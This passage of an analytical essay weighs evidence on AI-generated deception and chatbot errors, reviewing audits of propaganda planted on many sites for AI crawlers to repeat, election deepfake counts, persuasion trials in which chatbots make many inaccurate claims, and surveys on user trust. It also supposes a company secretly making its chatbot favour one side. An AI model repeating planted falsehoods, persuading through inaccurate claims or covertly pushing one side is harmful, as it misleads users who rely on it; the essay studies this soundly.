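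Demos also has evidence of intent. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the research, describes pages full of statistics and invented chains of sources, written with little hedging and spread over many sites so that one source looked like several. He adds that 98% of the pages the team audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence by itself, since an ordinary website may use the same settings, but the fabricated sourcing is hard to explain as an accident.

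Higher figures sometimes come from counting citations. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' finding that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of responses about global conflicts. That study measured how often answers cited state-aligned media, and an answer can cite a Russian ministry in order to dispute its claims. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, and only two links to the Pravda network. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material supporting a pro-Russian view, so the user's wording affects the result.

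Planting propaganda therefore seems to work some of the time, mostly on topics with few competing sources. A working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, described by NPR, likewise found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But these audits mostly used questions about false stories or divisive topics, and nobody knows how many people ask chatbots such questions. NPR also found that AI answers cited state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to it, so chatbots may be inheriting an old problem from search engines.

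### Where the cases belong

Voluntary use and deception can occur separately or together:

| Case | Did the person ask a machine for the text? | Is she wrong about who or what wrote it? | Did someone plant the falsehood? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a knowing user a wrong date | Yes | No | No | Voluntary use |
| A chatbot garbles a real article and credits the outlet | Yes | No | No | Voluntary use |
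| A searcher reads a summary that she knows is AI-made | No, she only asked a question | No | No | Neither, though the errors resemble a chatbot's |
| A searcher takes an AI summary for human writing | No, she only asked a question | Yes | No | Deception, perhaps without a deceiver |
| A chatbot repeats a forged report or planted propaganda | Yes | No | Yes | Both |

The last case complicates any comparison of the two risks. A user reads the lie in a chatbot's answer only because a propagandist planted it and she asked a question. The harm therefore belongs in the totals for both deception and voluntary use, and adding those totals would count it twice.

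## How much AI-generated deception has misled people

The first premise of the argument is that deceptive AI-generated text adds little to the harm that human-written falsehoods already cause. If an AI-written hoax only replaces a human-written one, the public is no worse informed. Most of the research on this question is about elections, and much of it covers fake images, audio and video as well as text.

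### More, better and personalised misinformation

In 2023 many commentators feared that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier responded to all three fears in *Misinformation reloaded*. They argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people read. False stories are already plentiful and mostly free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A larger supply would change this only if many people wanted false stories and could not find enough.

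They also doubt that more convincing fakes would make much difference. Photoshop has let people produce realistic fake pictures for decades, but fact-checkers still struggle more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved fakes. AI can also help those outlets. For AI to benefit misinformation more than reliable news overall, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much, because people see far more reliable content than misleading content.

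Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If she starts reading 10% more misleading articles, she would need to read only 0.2% more reliable ones to add the same number. At that ratio, misinformation would remain a small part of what people read, but the extra misleading articles could still do harm, because a reliable article about the budget does not correct a false one about vaccines.

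AI makes it easy to tailor a message to every voter, but delivering each one still costs money, and studies of tailored political advertising have found small effects at best. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might pose as people on social media, befriend users and then feed them falsehoods. That idea now looks less remote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

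The 2023 article relies mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media. It acknowledges that AI could do more harm elsewhere, but also more good.

### Who reads false news

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They quote a 2024 review in *Nature* by Budak and colleagues, who found that people have little exposure to false and inflammatory content. Most of the exposure is among "a narrow fringe with strong motivations to seek out such information". For example, people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely than others to visit vaccine-sceptical websites.

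Many people can be harmed even when average exposure is low, since 1% of a country with 200 million adults is two million people. Simon and Altay answer that these people can already find as much false content as they want. If so, AI would add little to the existing harm, however large it is.

This research also weakens the idea that misinformation reaches people who never wanted it, while chatbots answer people who asked. If the people who read the most false articles went looking for them, both cases involve choice, and the difference is one of degree.

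What people are looking for may matter more in whether they are misled. A vaccine sceptic who visits a website for its anti-vaccine stories wants support for a view she already holds, so one more false story may change her beliefs very little. A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline wants the correct date, so a wrong answer can give her a new false belief. But some chatbot users, such as those who ask only for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view, are more like the sceptic.

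### What happened in the 2024 elections

Before 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote within two years, some commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and Altay gathered counts of how much AI-generated material people then found:

| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
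| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers had checked | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers had identified during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined.

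These counts agree well with one another, but they measure shares of items rather than of views, so a fake that millions of people watched counts the same as one that nobody noticed. They also include only material that someone recognised as AI-generated. Faked videos often have visible flaws, but a false paragraph usually contains nothing to show whether a person or a machine wrote it. The counts are therefore weaker evidence about text, the subject of the premise, than about deepfakes.

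Kapoor and Narayanan's study of 78 election deepfakes, collected from around the world by the magazine WIRED, has similar limits. About half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Such a collection leaves out fakes that never came to public attention, and it cannot show how many people believed the ones that did. AI may also have led people to make fakes that they could have made by other means but would not have bothered to.

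The best-known case is a fake audio clip that went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, in which the pro-European candidate appeared to be involved in electoral fraud. A pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay consider the clip's effect unclear, since distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment could explain both the result and the clip's wide spread.

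They also doubt that seeing such material would have changed many votes. In one field experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effects. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Convincing forgeries differ from ordinary ads, but forgers also have to persuade voters who already have strong loyalties and many other sources of information.

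Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. One of their reasons is that mass persuasion would have shown up as discrepancies in the polls. This is weak evidence, because polls are often wrong by a few points for other reasons, and a few points can decide an election. The low counts and the advertising experiments support their conclusion better.

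### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

AI was much more common in American campaign ads in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, found that campaigns had spent $137 million on 220 AI-made videos by 11 October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). It had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a later total of $187 million.

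These totals measure the use of AI, not deception. They include videos in which AI only replaced stock footage of, for example, a handshake. At the other extreme, an ad for the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented monologue on God and gender.

More than 70% of the 220 video ads did not disclose their use of AI, and the true share may be higher. The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads through news reports, its own monitoring and a search for AI disclaimers (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The disclaimer search finds only ads that disclose their use of AI, so the project is more likely to have missed ads without a disclaimer.

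Spending also does not measure how many voters an ad misled. The field experiments suggest that campaigns can spend heavily on ads and change very few minds. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people mistake parody for real content when they scroll quickly. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI-made and still be influenced by it. Both have relevant expertise, but neither offered a measurement.

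Even so, the 2026 figures show that one argument for the premise no longer holds. Simon and Altay had reasoned that AI could not have had much effect in 2024 because campaigns seldom used it to persuade. Anyone who makes the same case about 2026 has to argue instead that political advertising has little effect.

Fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them. Ridout fears that AI ads will lead voters to believe nothing at all. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after learning that it was fake. They saw only one short clip and the researchers did not follow up, so the effect may have been brief. But a meta-analysis with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries gives some reason to take the worry seriously. It found that people are good at spotting false news but already too sceptical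 of true news, and more suspicion would make them more so.

### How persuasive chatbots can be

Experiments in which people talk with chatbots provide the best evidence that AI could mislead many people. The largest are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated how far they agreed with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular view. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated their agreement again.

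On average, the persuasive conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. These effects are large for political persuasion, but they are shifts in agreement with a policy, and people may agree more without changing their vote.

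The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points on average, which supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about personalisation.

Many of the claims were false, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

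| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind. A person could therefore leave one conversation with several new false beliefs, whether or not her opinion on the policy changed.

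The falsehoods themselves may not persuade people. The researchers told one model to use fabricated information and found no increase in its persuasiveness, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, after accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. A model that makes many claims probably just gets more of them wrong.

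People also seem bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Those experiments compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, which suggests that the advantage came from giving people more information in less time.

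When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation thus leaves only a small lasting change, though people who talk to a chatbot every week might be affected more.

At least for conversations, these trials are strong evidence against one possible reason for the premise, that people are hard to persuade. They did not test the other reason, that falsehoods are hard to distribute, because the researchers paid people to take part.

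### Whether people have to choose the conversation

An ad can play before a video whether or not the viewer wants it, but a conversation with a chatbot requires the person to reply. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this difference would cost a campaign. In their survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates and real campaign ads. In the first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state tuition at state colleges was still about five percentage points higher a month later.

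They then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and estimated the cost of each persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the expected lasting effect:

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Meta ad for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
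| Meta ad offering $1 to talk to a chatbot | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific, a survey platform | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because of the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how well a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real ads and used the lowest answer, 1%, but they assumed that the chatbot's effect would carry over in full. Using the median answer, 14%, would lower the cost of the YouTube ads to about $7 per persuaded voter ($0.05 ÷ 0.007). The calculation therefore doesn't show that chatbots persuade people more cheaply, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate how well chatbots work.

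Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, an ad shown to 130 million Americans would start about 1.1 million conversations and win an estimated 57,000 votes. That many votes could decide a close election, but a campaign would struggle to reach so many people, and the estimate again assumes that the chatbot works as well as it did in the survey.

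In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. A false identity might still help a propagandist start a conversation, but the experiment could not test this because everyone in it had already agreed to take part.

Studies of recruited participants can measure how much a conversation changes the people who have it, but not how many people would choose to have it or how the rest would react. Participants' interest seems to have been partly genuine. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people the same amount if they stopped after two exchanges, yet participants continued for seven on average. But these people had signed up to answer surveys. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through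 Meta.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. A company that secretly made its chatbot favour one side would not need to recruit an audience. Like planted propaganda, this deception would work through voluntary use, since users would start the conversations themselves. The persuasion trials thus suggest that chatbots people choose to consult pose a greater danger than those that approach strangers, although an ordinary chatbot does not usually have instructions to win an argument.

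### Fraud and the scope of the premise

Deception can do clear harm outside politics even if it fools very few people. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to send 100,000 messages that appear to come from a relative in trouble, and 20 people each send him $5,000. He has taken $100,000, although 99.98% of the recipients lost nothing and a study of average beliefs would find no effect. The difficulty of reaching and persuading a mass audience therefore gives little protection against such fraud.

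The need for human workers once limited the scale of such schemes, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI systems could remove that need. Impersonation fits the concern about deception exactly, since the victim would not have paid if she had known who was writing. Even *Misinformation reloaded* does not treat AI deception as harmless, since it mentions scams and identity theft as problems that exaggerated warnings about misinformation could overshadow.

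Premise 1 is therefore too broad. But the argument's conclusion is about what people know, and fraud victims mainly lose money, so the argument's supporters can narrow the premise to say that deceptive AI text has added little to false beliefs about public affairs. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence for rich democracies up to the end of 2024, though it is more certain for deepfakes than for text.

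It is harder to say whether the narrower premise will stay true. Campaigns now use AI far more, and the trials show that a conversation with a chatbot can change minds and spread false claims that people fail to notice. The main obstacle is that few strangers answer when one invites them to talk. If propagandists find a cheap way around this, deception could cause much more harm than it did in 2024.

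## What users know about chatbot errors

The argument's second premise is that people who use chatbots know the answers are sometimes false. Opinion polls are consistent with this but do not establish it. They show that more and more people use AI although most say they do not trust it. However, the people who distrust AI are not necessarily the people who use it, and their distrust may have little to do with false answers.

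### Who uses chatbots and who trusts them

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and published the results in June as *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day. Searching for information is the most common purpose. 20% of adults ask chatbots for medical advice, and 13% get news from them.

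Pew's published questions do not cover how accurate users think chatbots' answers are. The closest one is about whether using chatbots helps or hurts how informed they are, and 58% of users said it helps, while 10% said it hurts. Those who said it helps may still know about the errors, because a source that is sometimes wrong can still teach people a lot. Pew did ask non-users about accuracy, and 45% said a major reason they didn't use chatbots was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information. Another 30% called this a minor reason.

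According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, the share of people who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% call AI their main source. Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, compared with 44% of users and 17% of non-users. The overall figure is so low mainly because about nine in ten respondents are non-users.

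In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine of those users say they regularly click through, although rounding makes this estimate imprecise and people may exaggerate how often they do it. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, so at least some of them evidently know that a chatbot's answer may need checking.

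The largest recent survey of workers is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% at least sometimes. The survey covers AI in general, but most of these employees use tools like ChatGPT.

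Employees who relied on AI without checking it may have thought it was always right or may have been in a hurry, so their reliance does not show what they knew. A better sign is that 56% of the employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Some may have misread a correct answer, but most people who blame AI for a mistake presumably know it can be wrong.

### Why low trust does not show knowing use

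Separate figures for chatbot use and distrust don't show how many people use chatbots they distrust. If half of a country's adults use chatbots and half distrust them, all of the users could be distrustful, or none of them.

Some people who distrust chatbots do avoid them. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots, and 45% of those, or about 23% of all adults, gave inaccuracy as a major reason. Polls of the general public include these nonusers' distrust, so they don't show how many people use chatbots despite knowing they are unreliable. The Reuters Institute also found that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between trust in AI and frequency of use at work, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

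In 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average trust in it fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The team suggests that employees lowered their expectations after encountering hallucinations. This is plausible, but average trust would also have fallen if only the employees who avoid AI had become more wary.

If the percentage of people who use AI and the percentage who distrust it add up to more than 100, some people must do both. For example, if 60% use AI and 60% distrust it, at least 20% must do both. This method works on the Melbourne survey and on two American polls, one by Quinnipiac University (reported in AI Directory, 2026) and one of 1,000 adults by Verasight (*How people are using AI while trust lags*).

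| Survey | Use AI | Have doubts | Must do both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | 66% use it regularly | 54% are wary about trusting AI | 20% of people, or 30% of users |
| Quinnipiac, US, March 2026 | 51% use it for research | 76% trust AI-generated information hardly ever or only some of the time | 27% of people, or 53% of users |
| Verasight, US, April 2025 | 61% use it | 62% say they can trust AI to provide correct information some or none of the time | 23.5% of people, or 38% of users |

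The last column gives minimums, so the true overlaps are probably larger. The minimums assume that everyone answered both questions, and sampling error could move them by several points. Even so, around half or more of the Americans who use AI for research seem to trust its information at most some of the time.

The Melbourne figures are less informative about false answers, because people can be wary of AI for many reasons. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may not doubt its answer to a tax question. Gillespie and colleagues found more scepticism about AI's safety, security and effect on society than about its technical ability to give helpful output. In the Pew survey, Americans under 30 were the adults most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48%).

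Even a survey that asks the same people about both use and trust may not show that they knowingly use a tool they consider inaccurate. In Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, two in three AI users agreed with the statement in the title. But most people familiar with AI also said they trusted it to be accurate, and they mainly distrusted it on privacy. Many of the users who agreed may therefore have been worried about their data rather than about errors.

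### What users say about accuracy

A proper test of whether users know chatbots are unreliable would ask them how often they think the answers to their own questions are wrong. No large survey seems to have asked for a number, but several have asked similar questions.

When Verasight asked how much of the time people can trust AI to provide correct information, only 2.6% chose "always". Even if all of them were among the 61% of the sample who used AI, they would make up only about 4% of users, so roughly 19 in 20 users did not regard AI as infallible. Most American users therefore almost certainly know that chatbots' answers are sometimes false, which is all the premise requires.

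Users also have doubts about the health information chatbots give, where errors can be dangerous. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 about where they get health information. According to Healthcare Dive, 18% of those who got it from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, while 23% rated it not too or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of those who got information from doctors and other health care providers rated it very or extremely accurate.

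Many people seem to find chatbots useful without considering them highly accurate. In another Pew survey, from June 2026, 47% of people who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% called it unhelpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. The two surveys defined users differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the helpfulness and accuracy ratings is large.

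Pew Research Center found that about half of the Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. Many also say they are not sure what is true. They know that errors occur but cannot always identify them.

The people who use chatbots most are less likely to doubt them. In the health survey, 45% of those who often turned to chatbots rated the information highly accurate, compared with 18% of all users. People who trust chatbots may ask more often, or good experiences may lead people to ask again. A survey that counts each user once will therefore overstate the share of answers that go to people who doubt them. If 20 of 100 users ask ten questions a day and the other 80 ask one, the 20 heavy users receive 200 of the 280 daily answers, or 71%.

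These surveys also cannot show whether users have the right amount of doubt. A respondent who answers "somewhat accurate" could mean that 60% of answers are right or that 95% are, and error rates vary so much by topic and product that either figure could be correct.

### Whether users can tell which answers are wrong

A user can know how often a chatbot errs without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Suppose two voters each read 100 chatbot answers about voting, of which 86 are right. The first is 86% confident in every answer. The second is 95% confident in the right answers and 30% confident in the wrong ones, which also averages about 86%. Both judge the chatbot's overall reliability accurately, but only the second can tell which answers to check.

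Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested both kinds of knowledge. They asked GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and asked a version of GPT-4o trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers.

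The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that the software computes but does not normally show to users. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter relative to the other options. For trivia questions, the researchers gave the model its own answer and measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true.

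When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants were barely better than chance at telling which answers were wrong, even though the software had computed a much better indicator.

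Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This result needs some caution because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant used to a more reliable chatbot would have been overconfident here even if her expectations were reasonable for everyday use. This problem does not affect the poor score for telling right answers from wrong ones, because that score depends on the order of a person's estimates, not on how high they are.

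In a second experiment, people's confidence rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Each participant saw some long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some short ones (34 words) and some bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (about nine words). The score for telling right from wrong was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements. Long answers may look more trustworthy because a detailed explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge, but a language model can produce one just as easily for a wrong answer.

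Participants were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in ones that began with "I am sure". In the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs to find a better one.

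The experiment may underestimate how well people can judge a chatbot's answers in daily life. Most participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects, and those who judged trivia answers were told not to look anything up. A nurse who asks about a familiar drug can compare the answer with what they already know. But people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which puts them in much the same position as the participants. The models tested are also several generations old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. These results don't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier to spot.

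### AI literacy and overconfidence

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found a weak tendency for people who understand AI better to judge it less accurately. In their first study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once about each problem. On average they solved 13 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. They were nearly as confident in their wrong answers (77 on a 100-point scale) as in their right ones (82).

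Participants also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. Their average guess was nearly 18, but ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs of the test. A few people seem to have typed impossible numbers, which distorts the average guess, though groups without such entries also guessed about 18. These users therefore expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the problems, when it actually solved 68%.

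At the end, participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. A correlation of this size accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. In the second study, these participants were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the first study found no clear relationship.

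Because participants rated their own literacy, the result may only show that people who overrate their knowledge of AI also overrate their test scores. Most researchers in this field have the same difficulty. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure AI skills, counts 13 scales that use self-ratings and only three that test performance. Robin Welsch, one of the logic study's researchers, gave Aalto University another explanation, that AI literacy may be very technical and not help people to "interact fruitfully with AI systems". For example, someone can know how a model predicts tokens without knowing which logic problems it gets wrong.

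People who worked without AI were also overconfident, so ChatGPT was not the only cause. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and 207 of them worked without AI. This group solved 9.7 problems on average and thought they had solved 13.6. They overestimated their scores by about as much as the ChatGPT users did, and were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People are generally bad at judging their own performance, and using ChatGPT raised their scores without improving that judgment.

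Other research is mixed. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores when predicting how they would do on a later six-question test. They did so by an average of 0.5 points in the group that had used AI and 0.9 in the group that had not, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three rounds of problem-solving. As their use of AI rose, they became less confident in their ability to verify answers, and the gap between how well they thought they had done and how well they had actually done widened, particularly on complex problems. The results may differ because the first study measured predictions about one's own later performance, while the second measured judgements about problems solved with AI.

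Premise 2 is therefore true as a claim about general awareness. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, but they have little idea which answers are mistaken. To see how little their sense of doubt would help, suppose a voter has 100 answers, 14 of them wrong, and time to check 20. If she picks 20 at random, she will find about three of the errors. If she separates right from wrong as well as the participants judging trivia did, and checks the 20 answers she trusts least, she will find about four. Using the model's internal confidence instead would find about seven. (The last two estimates assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.)

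## Why people ask anyway

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that knowing about errors puts people off generative AI. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users and non-users were about equally aware of them. After accounting for people's familiarity with AI and their attitudes to it, the researchers found no relationship between using it and thinking that it often errs. But those attitudes included how useful people considered AI, so the analysis may have hidden the effect of errors on people who stopped finding it useful and gave it up.

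Many non-users told Pew that errors keep them away from chatbots. The argument's third premise is that others who know chatbots make mistakes ask them anyway, because knowing this does not remove their reasons for asking.

### Convenience, control and bias

Two interview studies asked people why they get news and information from AI. In the smaller one, at Northwestern University, all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. They described it as more convenient, less biased and more efficient at giving comprehensive information, according to CJR. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said convenience made the trade-off worth it for most of what the participants were doing.

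*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger study, in which the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in the US and India. Interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. One American called chatbots "an 80/20 source" that gives "80% of the information in 20% of the effort", and added that one has to be careful about relying on that 80%.

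Chatbots can save people a lot of time. An Indian interviewee had ChatGPT plan a five-day trip to Dubai in 15 to 20 seconds, and estimated the same job would take four to five hours with travel blogs and booking sites. Interviewees also liked asking follow-up questions and setting the level of difficulty. One student would tell ChatGPT that an exam was ten minutes away and ask for a simpler explanation. Many complained that news stories start in the middle, and asked chatbots for the missing background, such as how another country's legal system works. They were also glad to avoid advertisements, sidebars and paywalls, though Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues note that this could change as companies look for revenue.

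None of these reasons depends on the chatbot always being right. For example, people who know that chatbots make mistakes find paywalls just as annoying as people who don't.

Some people consult chatbots because they think the answers are less biased. Unlike the other reasons, this is a belief about the quality of the answers. The CNTI interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots are less biased. Several Americans considered chatbots unbiased because these tools draw on outlets with different points of view. Many Indian interviewees wanted to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although chatbots learn largely from what those media publish.

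Some evidence supports those who see less bias in chatbots. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares 13,777 news articles with 41,331 summaries of them by three AI-powered browsers. The summaries were less politically biased than the articles. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in its summary, so a reader may get a more neutral account with more factual errors. The result may not apply to chatbots' answers in general, because a browser summarising a given article does not have to choose its sources.

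Both interview studies used small and unusual samples. CNTI recruited only people who use chatbots at least once a week and follow the news at least somewhat closely. Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 75% of American adults never get news from chatbots and fewer than 1% prefer them to other news sources. CNTI's report generally includes any theme that at least three interviewees in one country shared, according to its *About This Study*. The interviews therefore show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common each reason is.

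The recruitment rule also affects the finding that errors had not put interviewees off. Well over half had received inaccurate information at least once, and none called such problems a deal breaker. But anyone who had given up chatbots because of errors was ineligible, so the study can show only that some people keep using them despite errors. One Indian interviewee had lost money by following a chatbot's advice and still asked it to analyse the prospects of different stocks, though now with a good deal of scepticism.

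### Cost, waiting and embarrassment

For health questions, the alternative is often a doctor, who is usually more reliable than a chatbot but harder to reach. In two American polls published in 2026, people gave their reasons for turning to AI. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults, of whom 458 had used AI for health information in the past year. West Health and Gallup polled 5,660 adults and asked those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days why they had done so (*Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*, 2026).

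| Reason | KFF: a "major reason" | West Health: a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65% | 71% |
| Looking things up before seeing a doctor | 41% | 59% |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately | 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person |
| Cost | 19% could not afford to see a provider | 14% were unable to pay; 27% did not want to pay |
| Access | 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 16% could not reach a provider; 21% had no time to make an appointment |
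| Opening hours | Not listed | 42% wanted help outside business hours |
| Past treatment | Not listed | 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider |
| Curiosity | Not listed | 67% wondered what AI would say |

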